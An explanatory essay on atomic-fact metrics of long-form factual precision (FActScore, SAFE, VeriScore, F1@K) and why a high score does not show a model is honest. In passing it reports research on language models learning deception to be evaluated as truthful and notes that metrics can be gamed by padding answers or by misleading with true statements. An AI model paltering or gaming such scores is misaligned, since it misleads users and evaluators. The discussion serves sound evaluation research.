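# Atomic-fact metrics of long-form factual precision, and what they miss about honesty

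## What factual precision and honesty mean

Atomic-fact metrics automatically measure how well a reference source supports a language model's long answers. A program splits an answer into short claims, compares each claim with Wikipedia or web search results, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Well-known examples are FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore. Researchers use these scores to compare and train models. Factual precision is a different property from honesty, so treating a high score as a sign of an honest model, as some researchers have, requires several further assumptions.

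The following answer is invented, and so is the ferry company in it. Someone asks a model whether Brandt Ferries is a safe company to travel with, and the model replies:

> Brandt Ferries has run services to the outer islands since 1974. It carried 210,000 passengers last year. All four of its ships passed their latest safety inspection. No passenger has died on a Brandt ship in the past two years.

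Every sentence in the answer is true in the story. But the answer omits that a fifth Brandt ship capsized three years ago, that 31 passengers drowned, and that investigators found forged maintenance records, so a reader would come away with a false picture of the company. A metric that compared each sentence with the company's annual report and the accident register would still give the answer full marks.

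### Truth and belief

Long-form generation means producing answers that run to several sentences or paragraphs, rather than a single name or date. Such an answer makes many claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an atomic fact, also called an atomic claim, as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The third sentence of the ferry answer contains two atomic facts, that Brandt has four ships and that all four passed inspection.

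Factual precision is the share of a text's extracted claims that a chosen reference source supports. Factual recall is the share of the information an answer should contain that it does contain. The ferry answer has perfect precision but very poor recall for someone who asked about safety.

Min and colleagues check whether each claim is supported by a chosen reference source that readers consider trustworthy. They deliberately avoid scoring a text against a single global truth. Factual precision is therefore an indirect measure of truthfulness, which is a match between what someone says and what is the case. If the source is wrong, it can support a false claim, and if it is incomplete, it can fail to support a true one.

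Neither precision nor truthfulness refers to what the speaker thinks. Honesty does. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three relations that everyday talk runs together. A system is truthful if what it states is true. It is honest if it states only what it believes. It is "undeluded" if what it believes is true, a property that others call accuracy of belief. In logical shorthand, for any statement p:

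- truthful: the system states p → p
- honest: the system states p → the system believes p
- undeluded: the system believes p → p

A system that is honest, saying only what it believes, and undeluded, believing only what is true, is also truthful, because everything it says is true. But a truthful system need not be honest or undeluded, since it could believe that some of its true statements are false.

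Philosophers have collected cases of both kinds of mismatch. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon describes a man who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The announcement is false, but he believes it, so he is not lying. Mahon also retells a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. Ibbieta's statement is therefore true, but it is still a lie on the traditional definition. A checker with good evidence would mark Ibbieta's claim as supported and the sincere man's claim as unsupported, so anyone using those results to find the liar would pick the wrong man.

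(Mahon's own vocabulary can confuse a reader who comes from the AI literature. He calls a statement "truthful" when the speaker believes it, so for him a truthful statement may be false. In work on language models "truthful" usually refers to the facts, and "honest" to the belief.)

### Lying, and misleading without lying

Under the traditional definition, a person lies when they make a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false, and the listener need not believe it. The definition does require a statement, so lies of omission do not count as lies under this definition.

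So a person can mislead without lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. She has said nothing she believes to be false, but she has tried to give John a false belief. Misleading someone with literally true statements is called paltering. The ferry answer is a palter if its author chose those four facts to reassure.

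Philosophers have challenged the traditional definition in several ways. Some count any statement made with intent to deceive as a lie, which would make Mary a liar. Others also count deliberately withholding information, even when no statement is made. Several philosophers have argued instead that a lie needs no intent to deceive, a debate that the paper *Lying and Deception* takes up. A sincere mistake is not a lie under any of these definitions.

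A related disagreement about AI systems is whether misleading people with true statements is a failure of truthfulness or of honesty. Evans and colleagues have a "broad" sense of truthfulness that rules it out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prohibits it under honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, honesty includes asserting only what one believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions through framing. Honesty in this wider sense means that speakers say what they believe and don't intend to mislead. This is the sense that matters to someone deciding whether to board the ferry. A model could give the ferry answer and still be honest in the narrow sense, since it may believe all four sentences.

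Belief and intent are awkward terms to apply to a language model, and researchers have mostly replaced them with something observable. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided that answer agrees with its replies to related questions. Other researchers use the probability that the model assigns to a statement. Evans and colleagues describe AI "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for, which requires no evidence of human-like intention. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) formally defines deception within structural causal games, which are mathematical models of how the decisions of several agents bring about outcomes. In its experiments with language models, the goal that could give rise to deception was to be evaluated as truthful, so a good score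 on a truthfulness test may not show that a model is honest.

### From a high score to an honest model

Suppose a model's answers score 95 percent on an atomic-fact metric, and someone concludes that the model is honest. The argument below lays out what would have to be true for that conclusion to follow. It is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any metric's designers.

1. The reference source supports nearly all of the claims extracted from the model's answers.
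2. An unsupported claim is the kind of failure that matters.
3. If each claim is true, the whole answer gives a true account.
4. What the answer leaves out does not matter.
5. How strongly the answer asserts its claims does not matter.
6. What the model says is what it believes.

Therefore the model is honest.

Only premise 1 is a measurement, and even its "nearly all" allows exceptions. An answer with 40 claims and a score of 95 percent still contains two that the source does not support. Premise 2 is that the metric counts the right errors. This would be doubtful if many unsupported claims were true statements that the source did not mention, or sincere mistakes with no bearing on honesty.

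Premises 3, 4 and 5 concern the differences between an answer and the list of claims a program extracts from it. An answer has an order and an emphasis, and readers draw conclusions from which sentences appear next to each other. It covers some matters and omits others. It also expresses a degree of confidence. "Brandt has four ships" and "I think Brandt has four ships" commit the speaker to different things. A verdict of "supported" on every claim applies to the whole answer only if none of these features can mislead.

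Premise 6 already amounts to honesty in the narrow sense, so anyone who grants it outright doesn't need the score to reach that half of the conclusion. The score supports that half only if high precision is itself a reason to accept the premise. It may be, since accidents like Ibbieta's are rare, and a speaker who produces hundreds of true and specific claims is probably drawing on what it takes to be true. But this is an empirical argument about how models come to say what they say, and it may hold in some conditions and fail in others. For example, a model writing a biography has less reason to depart from its beliefs than one told to sell something.

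### What the metrics' authors claim

Min and colleagues call factual precision "only one aspect" of factuality. Their score does not penalise a model for declining to answer too often or for offering few facts, so they recommend reporting it with the abstention rate and the average number of facts per answer. They also warn that the metric may not suit nuanced human-written text that includes "intentional or implicit deception". This warning leaves open whether a model's text could be deceptive in the same way. If it could, the metric may not suit that text either.

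Later work uses similar terms. *FactBench* (2024), a benchmark built on prompts from real users, uses the same formula, also calls it factual precision, and does not evaluate factual recall. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to be more factual, uses the broader label "factuality score" for an aggregate of verdicts on atomic statements, but its definition mentions only the statements and a body of reference text. None of the three definitions refers to what the model believes.

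### Where factuality has passed for honesty

Ren and colleagues argue that developers often treat truthfulness benchmarks as evaluations of honesty, when those benchmarks mostly measure whether a model's beliefs are correct. A model then looks more honest merely because it knows more. As an example, they quote Anthropic describing its honesty evaluations in 2023 as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information".

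Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* fits the complaint, at least in part. Its section on honesty covers hallucinations (presenting something unreal as present), factual accuracy from memory, and faithfulness to long documents. None of these compares the model's statements with its beliefs. One of the improvements in honesty that the section reports is a 30 percent reduction in incorrect answers to questions about documents. But its test of factual accuracy, which used 150 open-ended questions, distinguished wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty, so a model could do better by saying that it was not sure. Declining to guess is connected with honesty, and a score that counted only correct answers would not measure it.

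Some system cards still group factual accuracy with honesty. The honesty chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 consists of tests with factual questions and tests with false premises, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading for "multilingual factual honesty". A heading is weak evidence that the two are being confused, and a question with a false premise does test whether a model will go along with something it may know to be untrue. *Honesty & Hallucinations* seems to separate the two more clearly in its account of Claude Mythos Preview, which includes both results on factual hallucination and a test that compares the model's statements with its beliefs.

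Anthropic's tests of factual recall used questions with known answers and did not split long texts into claims. For an atomic-fact score under the name of honesty, the clearest case comes from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe long-form generation as a "helpful-and-honest" objective. They define "factual helpfulness" as coverage of the relevant and correct facts, which is recall. They define "factual honesty" as the truthfulness of the generated claims, and their formula for it is the number of true claims in the answer divided by the number of all claims. The ideal answer then maximises a weighted sum:

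U = α × recall + β × precision + γ × H

Here H stands for general qualities such as coherence and readability, and the Greek letters are weights. The sum accounts for honesty only through precision.

The method has more to do with belief than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues want the trained model to express what its base model, the version before this training, already knows. For each question they draw eight answers from the base model, extract the claims, and look each one up in a copy of Wikipedia. The claims that Wikipedia supports go into a checklist of facts for the trained model to cover. These claims, along with those that Wikipedia refutes, are also used to train a second model to score the truthfulness of new claims. So the procedure starts from something close to the base model's beliefs and then filters them by truth. If the base model held a settled but mistaken belief,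 it might make the same false claim in all eight answers, and the claim would then count as an example of what not to say. A model that repeated the claim would lose marks for "factual honesty" even though it was sincerely reporting its belief.

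## How FActScore turns a text into a percentage

Premise 1 of the argument above, that the reference source supports nearly all of a model's claims, depends on a procedure for counting and checking claims. Min and colleagues published one such procedure, FActScore, in 2023. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) credit it with pioneering the "decompose-then-verify" approach that SAFE and VeriScore later extended.

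### Splitting the text

Min and colleagues describe their atomic fact as similar to the "summarization content units" of the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2004 for judging summaries. These units are small pieces of meaning that different writers may word differently. The pyramid method gives a unit more weight if more human summaries include it, whereas FActScore gives every fact the same weight.

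Earlier work on factual accuracy often judged whole sentences, which is a problem when a sentence contains many facts. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A checker could label these as partially supported, but people may disagree about when the label applies. The checker could instead fail any sentence that contains an error, but then a mostly correct biography may score no better than a mostly invented one. Min and colleagues give an example of two short biographies that would both score zero under this rule, but score 66.7 and 10.0 percent when the unit is the atomic fact.

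In the automatic version of the procedure, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, receives one sentence at a time along with some worked examples. One example sentence gives Michael Collins's date of birth, describes him as a retired American astronaut and test pilot, and adds that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The example answer lists eight facts. Three of them overlap: Collins was the Command Module Pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If only the year were wrong, only one of the eight facts would be false, so the score depends partly on how finely InstructGPT divides each sentence.

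### The formula and its assumptions

Let M be a language model, X a set of prompts and C a reference source. When M answers a prompt x, call the answer y and its list of atomic facts A. Then:

- f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) ÷ (number of facts in A)
- FActScore(M) = the average of f(y) over all prompts in X that M answers

The ferry answer contains about five atomic facts, and the company's records support all of them, so f(y) = 5/5 = 100 percent.

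FActScore is an average over answers, not facts, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes one biography with 9 of 10 facts supported and another with 25 of 50. Its FActScore is 70 percent, the average of 90 and 50 percent, although the source supports only 34 of the 60 facts, or 57 percent. The average also leaves out every prompt the model declines to answer.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula. There must be no room for debate about whether the source supports a fact, every fact must be equally important, and the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Biographies mostly consist of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people well and is fairly self-consistent.

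Even so, people sometimes disagreed about whether a fact was supported. Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of the biographies independently. The two agreed on 96 percent of the facts for InstructGPT, 90 percent for ChatGPT and 88 percent for PerplexityAI, a product that combines a language model with web search. About 70 percent of the disagreements concerned facts on which careful readers could differ, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer". He produced a single music video, but no text in Wikipedia calls him a producer. Another 5 percent came from contradictions inside Wikipedia, which gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. Agreement of around 90 percent is high, but the researchers chose biographies for their lack of controversy. Answers to a question like "Is this ferry company safe?" would probably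 produce more disagreement.

FActScore treats every fact as equally important. That is a choice about what to count, so no agreement rate can confirm it. In an answer with 40 facts, one unsupported fact lowers the score by 2.5 percentage points, whether it concerns a person's middle name or a criminal conviction. A writer could also offset a serious error by adding correct trivia.

### The human study

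Min and colleagues first calculated FActScores by hand. They took 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly from 20 groups that combined five levels of prominence with four regions of the world. They then asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each person. InstructGPT proposed a split into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected it, dividing facts further in 18 percent of cases and merging them in 34 percent. A second group of annotators, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, gave each fact one of three labels:

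- **Supported:** Wikipedia shows that the fact is correct.
- **Not-supported:** Wikipedia contradicts the fact or does not settle it.
- **Irrelevant:** the fact does not belong in the biography, so the annotator does not check it.

Annotators were told to read each fact in the context of its original sentence, and to mark misleading facts as Not-supported even if they were literally true. In the instructions' example, a biography says that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced, and the annotator should reject that fact unless a later sentence mentions that they remarried. So the human version of FActScore can catch some half-truths, at least where a single fact is misleading by itself and Wikipedia contains the correction.

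The scores were 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI. These products date from 2022 and early 2023, so the scores are now only of historical interest. PerplexityAI's score surprised the researchers, since a system with a search engine could have earned 100 percent by copying the right Wikipedia page. Its citations were little help in finding errors, because 36.0 percent of its supported sentences had a citation and so did 37.6 percent of its unsupported sentences.

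The shares of each label show how the formula treats irrelevant facts and refusals.

| Percent | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | Score if irrelevant facts did not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | **42.5** | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | **58.3** | 64.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | **71.5** | 85.4 |

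The last column is a recalculation from the label shares and does not appear in the paper. ChatGPT's published score follows from the same shares:

50.0 ÷ (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) = 50.0 ÷ 85.8 = 58.3 percent

Irrelevant facts count in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones do. PerplexityAI loses the most from this, almost 14 points. Some of its irrelevant facts were about the wrong person, as when a prompt about John Estes produced a biography of the actor William Estes. Other facts were irrelevant because they elaborated on an unsupported one. If a biography wrongly places a singer in a television programme, the statement that the programme is a TV show is irrelevant to her biography.

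FActScore excludes refusals from the denominator. ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the prompts without lowering its score, while InstructGPT answered nearly all of them. If each refusal counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0 percent and InstructGPT 42.3 percent, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7. This would not be a fairer measure, because a model that doesn't know about a person should say so. But it shows that a FActScore is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

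### Rare people and later sentences

All three systems did worse on obscure people, probably because models see less about them in training. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the most prominent group to 16 percent for the rarest. PerplexityAI could look people up, but its score still fell by half. Earlier studies had found that search made models robust to rarity on short questions, but Min and colleagues did not find this for whole biographies.

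A model's overall score therefore depends on whom the researchers ask about. The 58.3 percent is an average over a deliberately even mix of famous and obscure people, and ChatGPT would have scored far higher on a list of heads of state. A model could also raise its score by declining to write about anyone obscure.

Precision also fell as a biography went on. Min and colleagues suggest two causes. Biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training data. Early mistakes can also lead to later ones, because a model continues from the text it has already written. They conclude that short-answer tests may miss errors that appear only in longer answers.

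### The automatic estimator

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers built a program to estimate the score. InstructGPT splits the answer into facts, and the program searches the person's Wikipedia page for the five passages that best match each one. It then gives a second language model, the judge, a prompt containing those passages, the fact and the question "True or False?" Min and colleagues call this method "Retrieve→LM".

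FActScore combined the model judge's verdict with a nonparametric check. The program hides each word or word fragment of the fact in turn. A different kind of language model, which predicts missing words by looking them up in a body of text, then calculates how probable the hidden word is. The fact passes the check if the average probability is above a threshold, and it counts as supported only if the judge also accepts it. The check can correct a judge that relies on stereotypes. For example, the judge accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the check rejected it using a passage that describes him as a Canadian architect.

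The program's task differs from the human annotators' task in two ways that affect the score. First, the judge is given the isolated fact and the retrieved passages but not the original sentence, and it isn't instructed to reject facts that are true but misleading. "Taylor and Burton divorced" would probably pass. Second, the judge has no label for irrelevance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) criticises FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore for giving credit to supported claims whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. FActScore's estimator limits this somewhat by searching only the page of the person in question.

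### Accurate averages from inaccurate verdicts

Min and colleagues evaluate the estimator mainly by its "error rate", the difference in percentage points between the estimated score and the human one. It does not measure the share of wrong verdicts. Suppose 70 of a text's 100 facts are supported. A program that rejects 15 of the supported facts and accepts 15 unsupported ones will still report a score of 70 percent. Its error rate is zero, although 30 of its 100 verdicts are wrong and it missed half of the unsupported facts.

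An appendix to the paper therefore also reports F1 for finding unsupported facts. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of facts rejected by the program that are really unsupported, and the share of unsupported facts that the program rejects. In the invented example, both shares and F1 are 50 percent. The table below gives the error rate in points (lower is better) and F1 in percent (higher is better). "LLaMA" is a small open model from Meta that researchers had trained further to follow instructions.

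| Judge | InstructGPT's text | ChatGPT's text | PerplexityAI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.5 / 52.2 | 8.3 / 45.0 | 21.5 / 25.7 |
| ChatGPT without Wikipedia | 39.6 / 40.0 | 31.7 / 25.4 | 3.3 / 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia | 5.1 / 87.5 | 6.8 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 65.8 |
| LLaMA with Wikipedia | 14.1 / 78.7 | 17.1 / 61.9 | 0.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA ensemble | 1.4 / 83.2 | 0.4 / 70.5 | 9.9 / 53.3 |

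The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 2 percent. In the table, the error is that low only for the best judge on each system's text, and the best judge varies by system. The LLaMA ensemble came within 1.4 points of the human score on InstructGPT and 0.4 on ChatGPT but was almost 10 points too low on PerplexityAI. Someone scoring a new model has no human labels to show which judge to trust. Min and colleagues recommend running two versions and reporting how well they correlate.

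Random guessing is off by only 7.5 points on InstructGPT's text, because it gives 50 percent and the true score happened to be 42.5. On PerplexityAI's text, ChatGPT without any reference material came within 3.3 points of the human score but found unsupported facts no better than chance. LLaMA with Wikipedia almost exactly matched the human score on the same text, but its F1 was only 51.1.

ChatGPT with Wikipedia judged individual facts best. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its overall scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were too high. The LLaMA ensemble made more mistakes, but on those two systems its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the ChatGPT judge's errors and found that in 70 percent of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. For instance, a checker may have to read the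 whole page to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

Errors that cancel out do little harm in a comparison of average scores, provided they cancel out to the same degree for every model. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic factuality metrics, found that they misestimate the accuracy of systems inconsistently, so a ranking can favour one system by accident. The cancelling doesn't help anyone who acts on the verdict for a single claim, for example by deleting that claim from an answer.

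Estimates for a single biography fall between these two levels in quality. Liu and colleagues used three newer decompose-then-verify metrics, with recent open models as judges, to score the 157 ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had labelled by hand. The automatic scores correlated strongly with the human ones, at 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but they were off by an average of 8 to 10 points per biography. The newer metrics are precise enough to distinguish a mostly accurate biography from a mostly invented one, but not one at 80 percent from one at 85.

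### FActScore with newer models

Min and colleagues ran their estimator on 6,500 biographies of 500 new people, written by humans and by 12 language models. Human biographies scored highest, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT were well ahead of the open models of early 2023. Scores from two versions of the estimator correlated at 0.99. Models with similar precision sometimes wrote very different amounts. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored around 40 percent, but Alpaca gave about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46.

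The original program relied on commercial models from OpenAI, which made it expensive to run, and on a version of LLaMA that later became hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rewrote it as *OpenFActScore*, which can use any model on the Hugging Face platform for splitting and checking. They tested four models against the human labels from 2023. Google's Gemma was the best checker overall, and its scores for the three original systems differed from the human scores by 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points. Olmo, a model whose developers also publish its training data, was nearly as good as Gemma at splitting but far too lenient at checking, overestimating InstructGPT's score by 24.6 points. Lage and Ostermann therefore recommend Olmo for splitting and Gemma for checking.

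They then rescored the biographies by ten models from the original study. The new percentages correlated at above 0.99 with those from both original estimators but were much lower.

| Model | Original, ChatGPT as judge | Original, LLaMA ensemble | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
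| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The same GPT-4 biographies score anywhere from 50 to 73 percent, depending on the column. The ranking of the models barely changes, with only GPT-4 and ChatGPT swapping places in one column. FActScore is therefore fairly reliable for ranking models that differ widely, provided the same program scores them all. An absolute figure such as "73 percent of its facts are supported" means little unless the reader knows which program judged the facts.

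The reference source matters at least as much. Amatya and colleagues gave 495 of the FActScore biography prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and to versions of it that they had trained to be more factual. They checked the claims with VeriScore, first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's average precision was 35.1 percent with web results and 14.0 percent with Wikipedia, and the ranking of the trained versions also changed. Part of the gap may come from checking errors. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, and among the claims they agreed on, they confirmed only 78 percent of the "unsupported" verdicts based on Wikipedia.

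Using web evidence, the researchers also confirmed 97 percent of the claims in their sample that VeriScore had accepted and 65 percent of those it had rejected. VeriScore's precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, the reverse of what Min and colleagues found with ChatGPT as the judge. The sample had only 300 claims, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The name FActScore now covers several different procedures. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with synthetic data, reports a "FActScore" that uses the model DeepSeek-V3 to split the text into facts and label each one Supported, Contradicted or Inconclusive. These labels separate false claims from claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover, although the final percentage counts both against the model being tested. The original code also differs from the published formula. By default, it lowers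 the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

OpenAI has used the FActScore prompts with its own measure, a "hallucination rate", so its results are not comparable with the percentages from 2023. For a group of models that included several versions of GPT-5, OpenAI reported rates between 1.0 and 5.7 percent when the models could browse the web. Without browsing, the rates ranged from 3.7 to 37.7 percent across a somewhat larger group. Every model had a higher rate on the biography prompts than on two other sets of long-form questions. Biographies of obscure people thus remained a hard test of memory, at least for the weaker models.

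### Limits that the authors state

Nearly all of the original evidence comes from biographies checked against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues tested one other domain by sending ChatGPT ten requests for summaries of research papers in natural language processing. Human checkers gave the summaries a score of 66.2 percent, and the estimator gave them 73.6 percent. They regard this as a sign that the method can work in other domains, but call the experiment very small. They advise against using FActScore where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, or where the reference source often contradicts itself.

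They also acknowledge that precision and recall can be hard to separate. An answer may contain only supported facts and still omit something so important that it fails to answer the question. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. The annotators' instructions did not address such omissions. Annotators were told to correct the facts in front of them and to add new information only when a correction required it.

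Min and colleagues apply the warning about "intentional or implicit deception" to human-written text and do not extend it to text from language models. Their own study makes it hard to limit the warning this way. PerplexityAI often copied search results directly into its biographies, including a journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman, which it presented as fact. A model that copies from the web can pass on a human author's slant or deception without aiming to deceive. The same may be true of a model trained on such text. If the copied statements are individually true and the reference source contains them, each will count as supported.

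## Checking claims by web search and rewarding completeness

FActScore looks for evidence on one Wikipedia page and gives no credit for completeness, which causes problems even with biographies. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but FActScore rejects the claim because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. On completeness, *FactAlign* points out that a model could earn a very high precision score by stating only the fact it is most confident about.

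In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues tried to fix both problems with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims with Google Search, and F1@K, a score that combines precision with a form of recall. They also published LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers.

### How SAFE checks a claim

SAFE prompts a language model, originally GPT-3.5 Turbo, to carry out five steps:

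1. **Extraction.** The model splits each sentence of the answer into atomic claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added.
2. **Revision.** It rewrites each claim so that the claim makes sense alone. "It carried 210,000 passengers last year" becomes "Brandt Ferries carried 210,000 passengers last year".
3. **Relevance check.** It decides whether the claim is worth checking, given the question.
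4. **Search.** It writes a query, sends it to Google and collects the results. By default it does this five times for each claim. In the version of the procedure that *FactAlign* uses, each new query can build on the earlier queries and what they found.
5. **Verdict.** It decides whether the results support the claim.

FActScore mostly didn't need to revise claims before checking them, because the person whose page it searched was already specified. Web search does need this revision, since a query such as "It carried 210,000 passengers" doesn't specify what "it" is.

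The relevance check is the most disputed step. It is meant to discard claims such as "The Nile River is in Egypt" from an answer about the Eiffel Tower. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and examined what the check removed. It discarded 11 percent of 211 claims, and 58 percent of the discarded claims were relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in reply to a question that asked for examples of beautiful castles. The other 42 percent were tautologies or not claims at all. Neither Song and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues found models making wholly irrelevant statements, and both groups dropped the step from their own evaluators. Dropping it is reasonable for ordinary answers but would be riskier for a model that had learned to pad its answers with easy facts, which neither group tested.

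SAFE is slow because it runs so many searches. Zhao and colleagues measured its speed and cost and tested its accuracy on 786 atomic facts from biographies. Three people with full internet access labelled each fact, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers also tested their own evaluator, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, BAFE rewrites the fact so that it makes sense on its own and runs a single Google search.

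| Method | Agreement with human majority | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's figure is low partly because its designers built it to estimate support from Wikipedia, and here it had to match people who could search the whole web. BAFE's lead over SAFE is more informative, since both use Google. Zhao and colleagues think SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and sometimes distract the model with irrelevant text. But they designed BAFE and ran the comparison themselves, and all the facts came from biographies.

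Another drawback of web evidence is that search results change, which makes scores from different dates difficult to compare (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *HalluLens*). A fixed copy of Wikipedia avoids this. When *FactAlign* replaced Google with such a copy, the number of supported claims per answer still correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. These correlations only show that the counts rise and fall together, and they could stay high even if Wikipedia supported far fewer claims in every answer. They are therefore compatible with the steep drop in precision that Amatya and colleagues found when they switched from web results to Wikipedia. The subjects also differed, since Amatya and colleagues asked about people, many of them obscure.

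### LongFact and F1@K

LongFact covers 38 topics in the humanities, the social sciences, science and technology, and other fields. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which are either about a particular thing ("objects" prompts), such as the ghost orchid, or about an idea ("concepts" prompts), such as how cloud computing changed data management. The range is narrower than the number of topics suggests. Song and colleagues observe that six topics, including medicine and philosophy, consist mostly of questions about who someone is. They add that Wei and colleagues used only the objects prompts to compare models and validated SAFE only on biographies.

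To calculate F1@K for one answer, let N be the number of claims, S the number the evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want.

- precision: P = S ÷ N
- recall: R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, the search results support 27 of them, and K is 60. Precision is 27/30 = 0.90 and recall is 27/60 = 0.45, so F1@K is (2 × 0.90 × 0.45) ÷ (0.90 + 0.45) = 0.60. Because F1@K is a harmonic mean, it is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average would be, so high precision cannot fully make up for a short answer.

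While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K), which in the example is 54/90, or 0.60. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score, so here any claim with a better than 30 percent chance is worth adding. If the model adds 30 more claims and only 12 are supported, it has 39 supported claims out of 60. Its precision falls from 0.90 to 0.65, but its F1@K rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Once the answer contains K supported claims, further claims can improve the score only by raising precision.

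F1@K also scores refusals as 0, whereas FActScore leaves them out of the average. An answer of "I don't know" has no supported claims, so it gets the same score as an answer in which every claim is false.

The choice of K can decide which of two models ranks higher. The table compares two hypothetical answers, a short one with 27 of 30 claims supported and a long one with 75 of 100.

| F1@K | K = 20 | K = 60 | K = 178 |
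|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, precision 0.90 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Long answer, precision 0.75 | 0.86 | **0.86** | **0.54** |

Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64 and K = 178. According to Bang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score at both values, with 95.0 percent at K = 64 but only 66.4 percent at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of all the models, 92.8 percent, but an F1@64 of only 73.5 percent. Together, these two figures imply roughly 39 supported facts per answer. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the ranking no longer matters, but it shows that the most precise model can score more than 20 points below the top model when the metric also rewards the number of supported facts.

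Whether that result is fair depends on what the user asked for. Wei and colleagues asked in each prompt for as many details and examples as possible, so a brief answer did not fully comply, but most people who ask a question don't want 64 facts. A count of facts also doesn't show whether they are the ones the reader needs. For example, with K = 5, the ferry answer would score a perfect 1.00.

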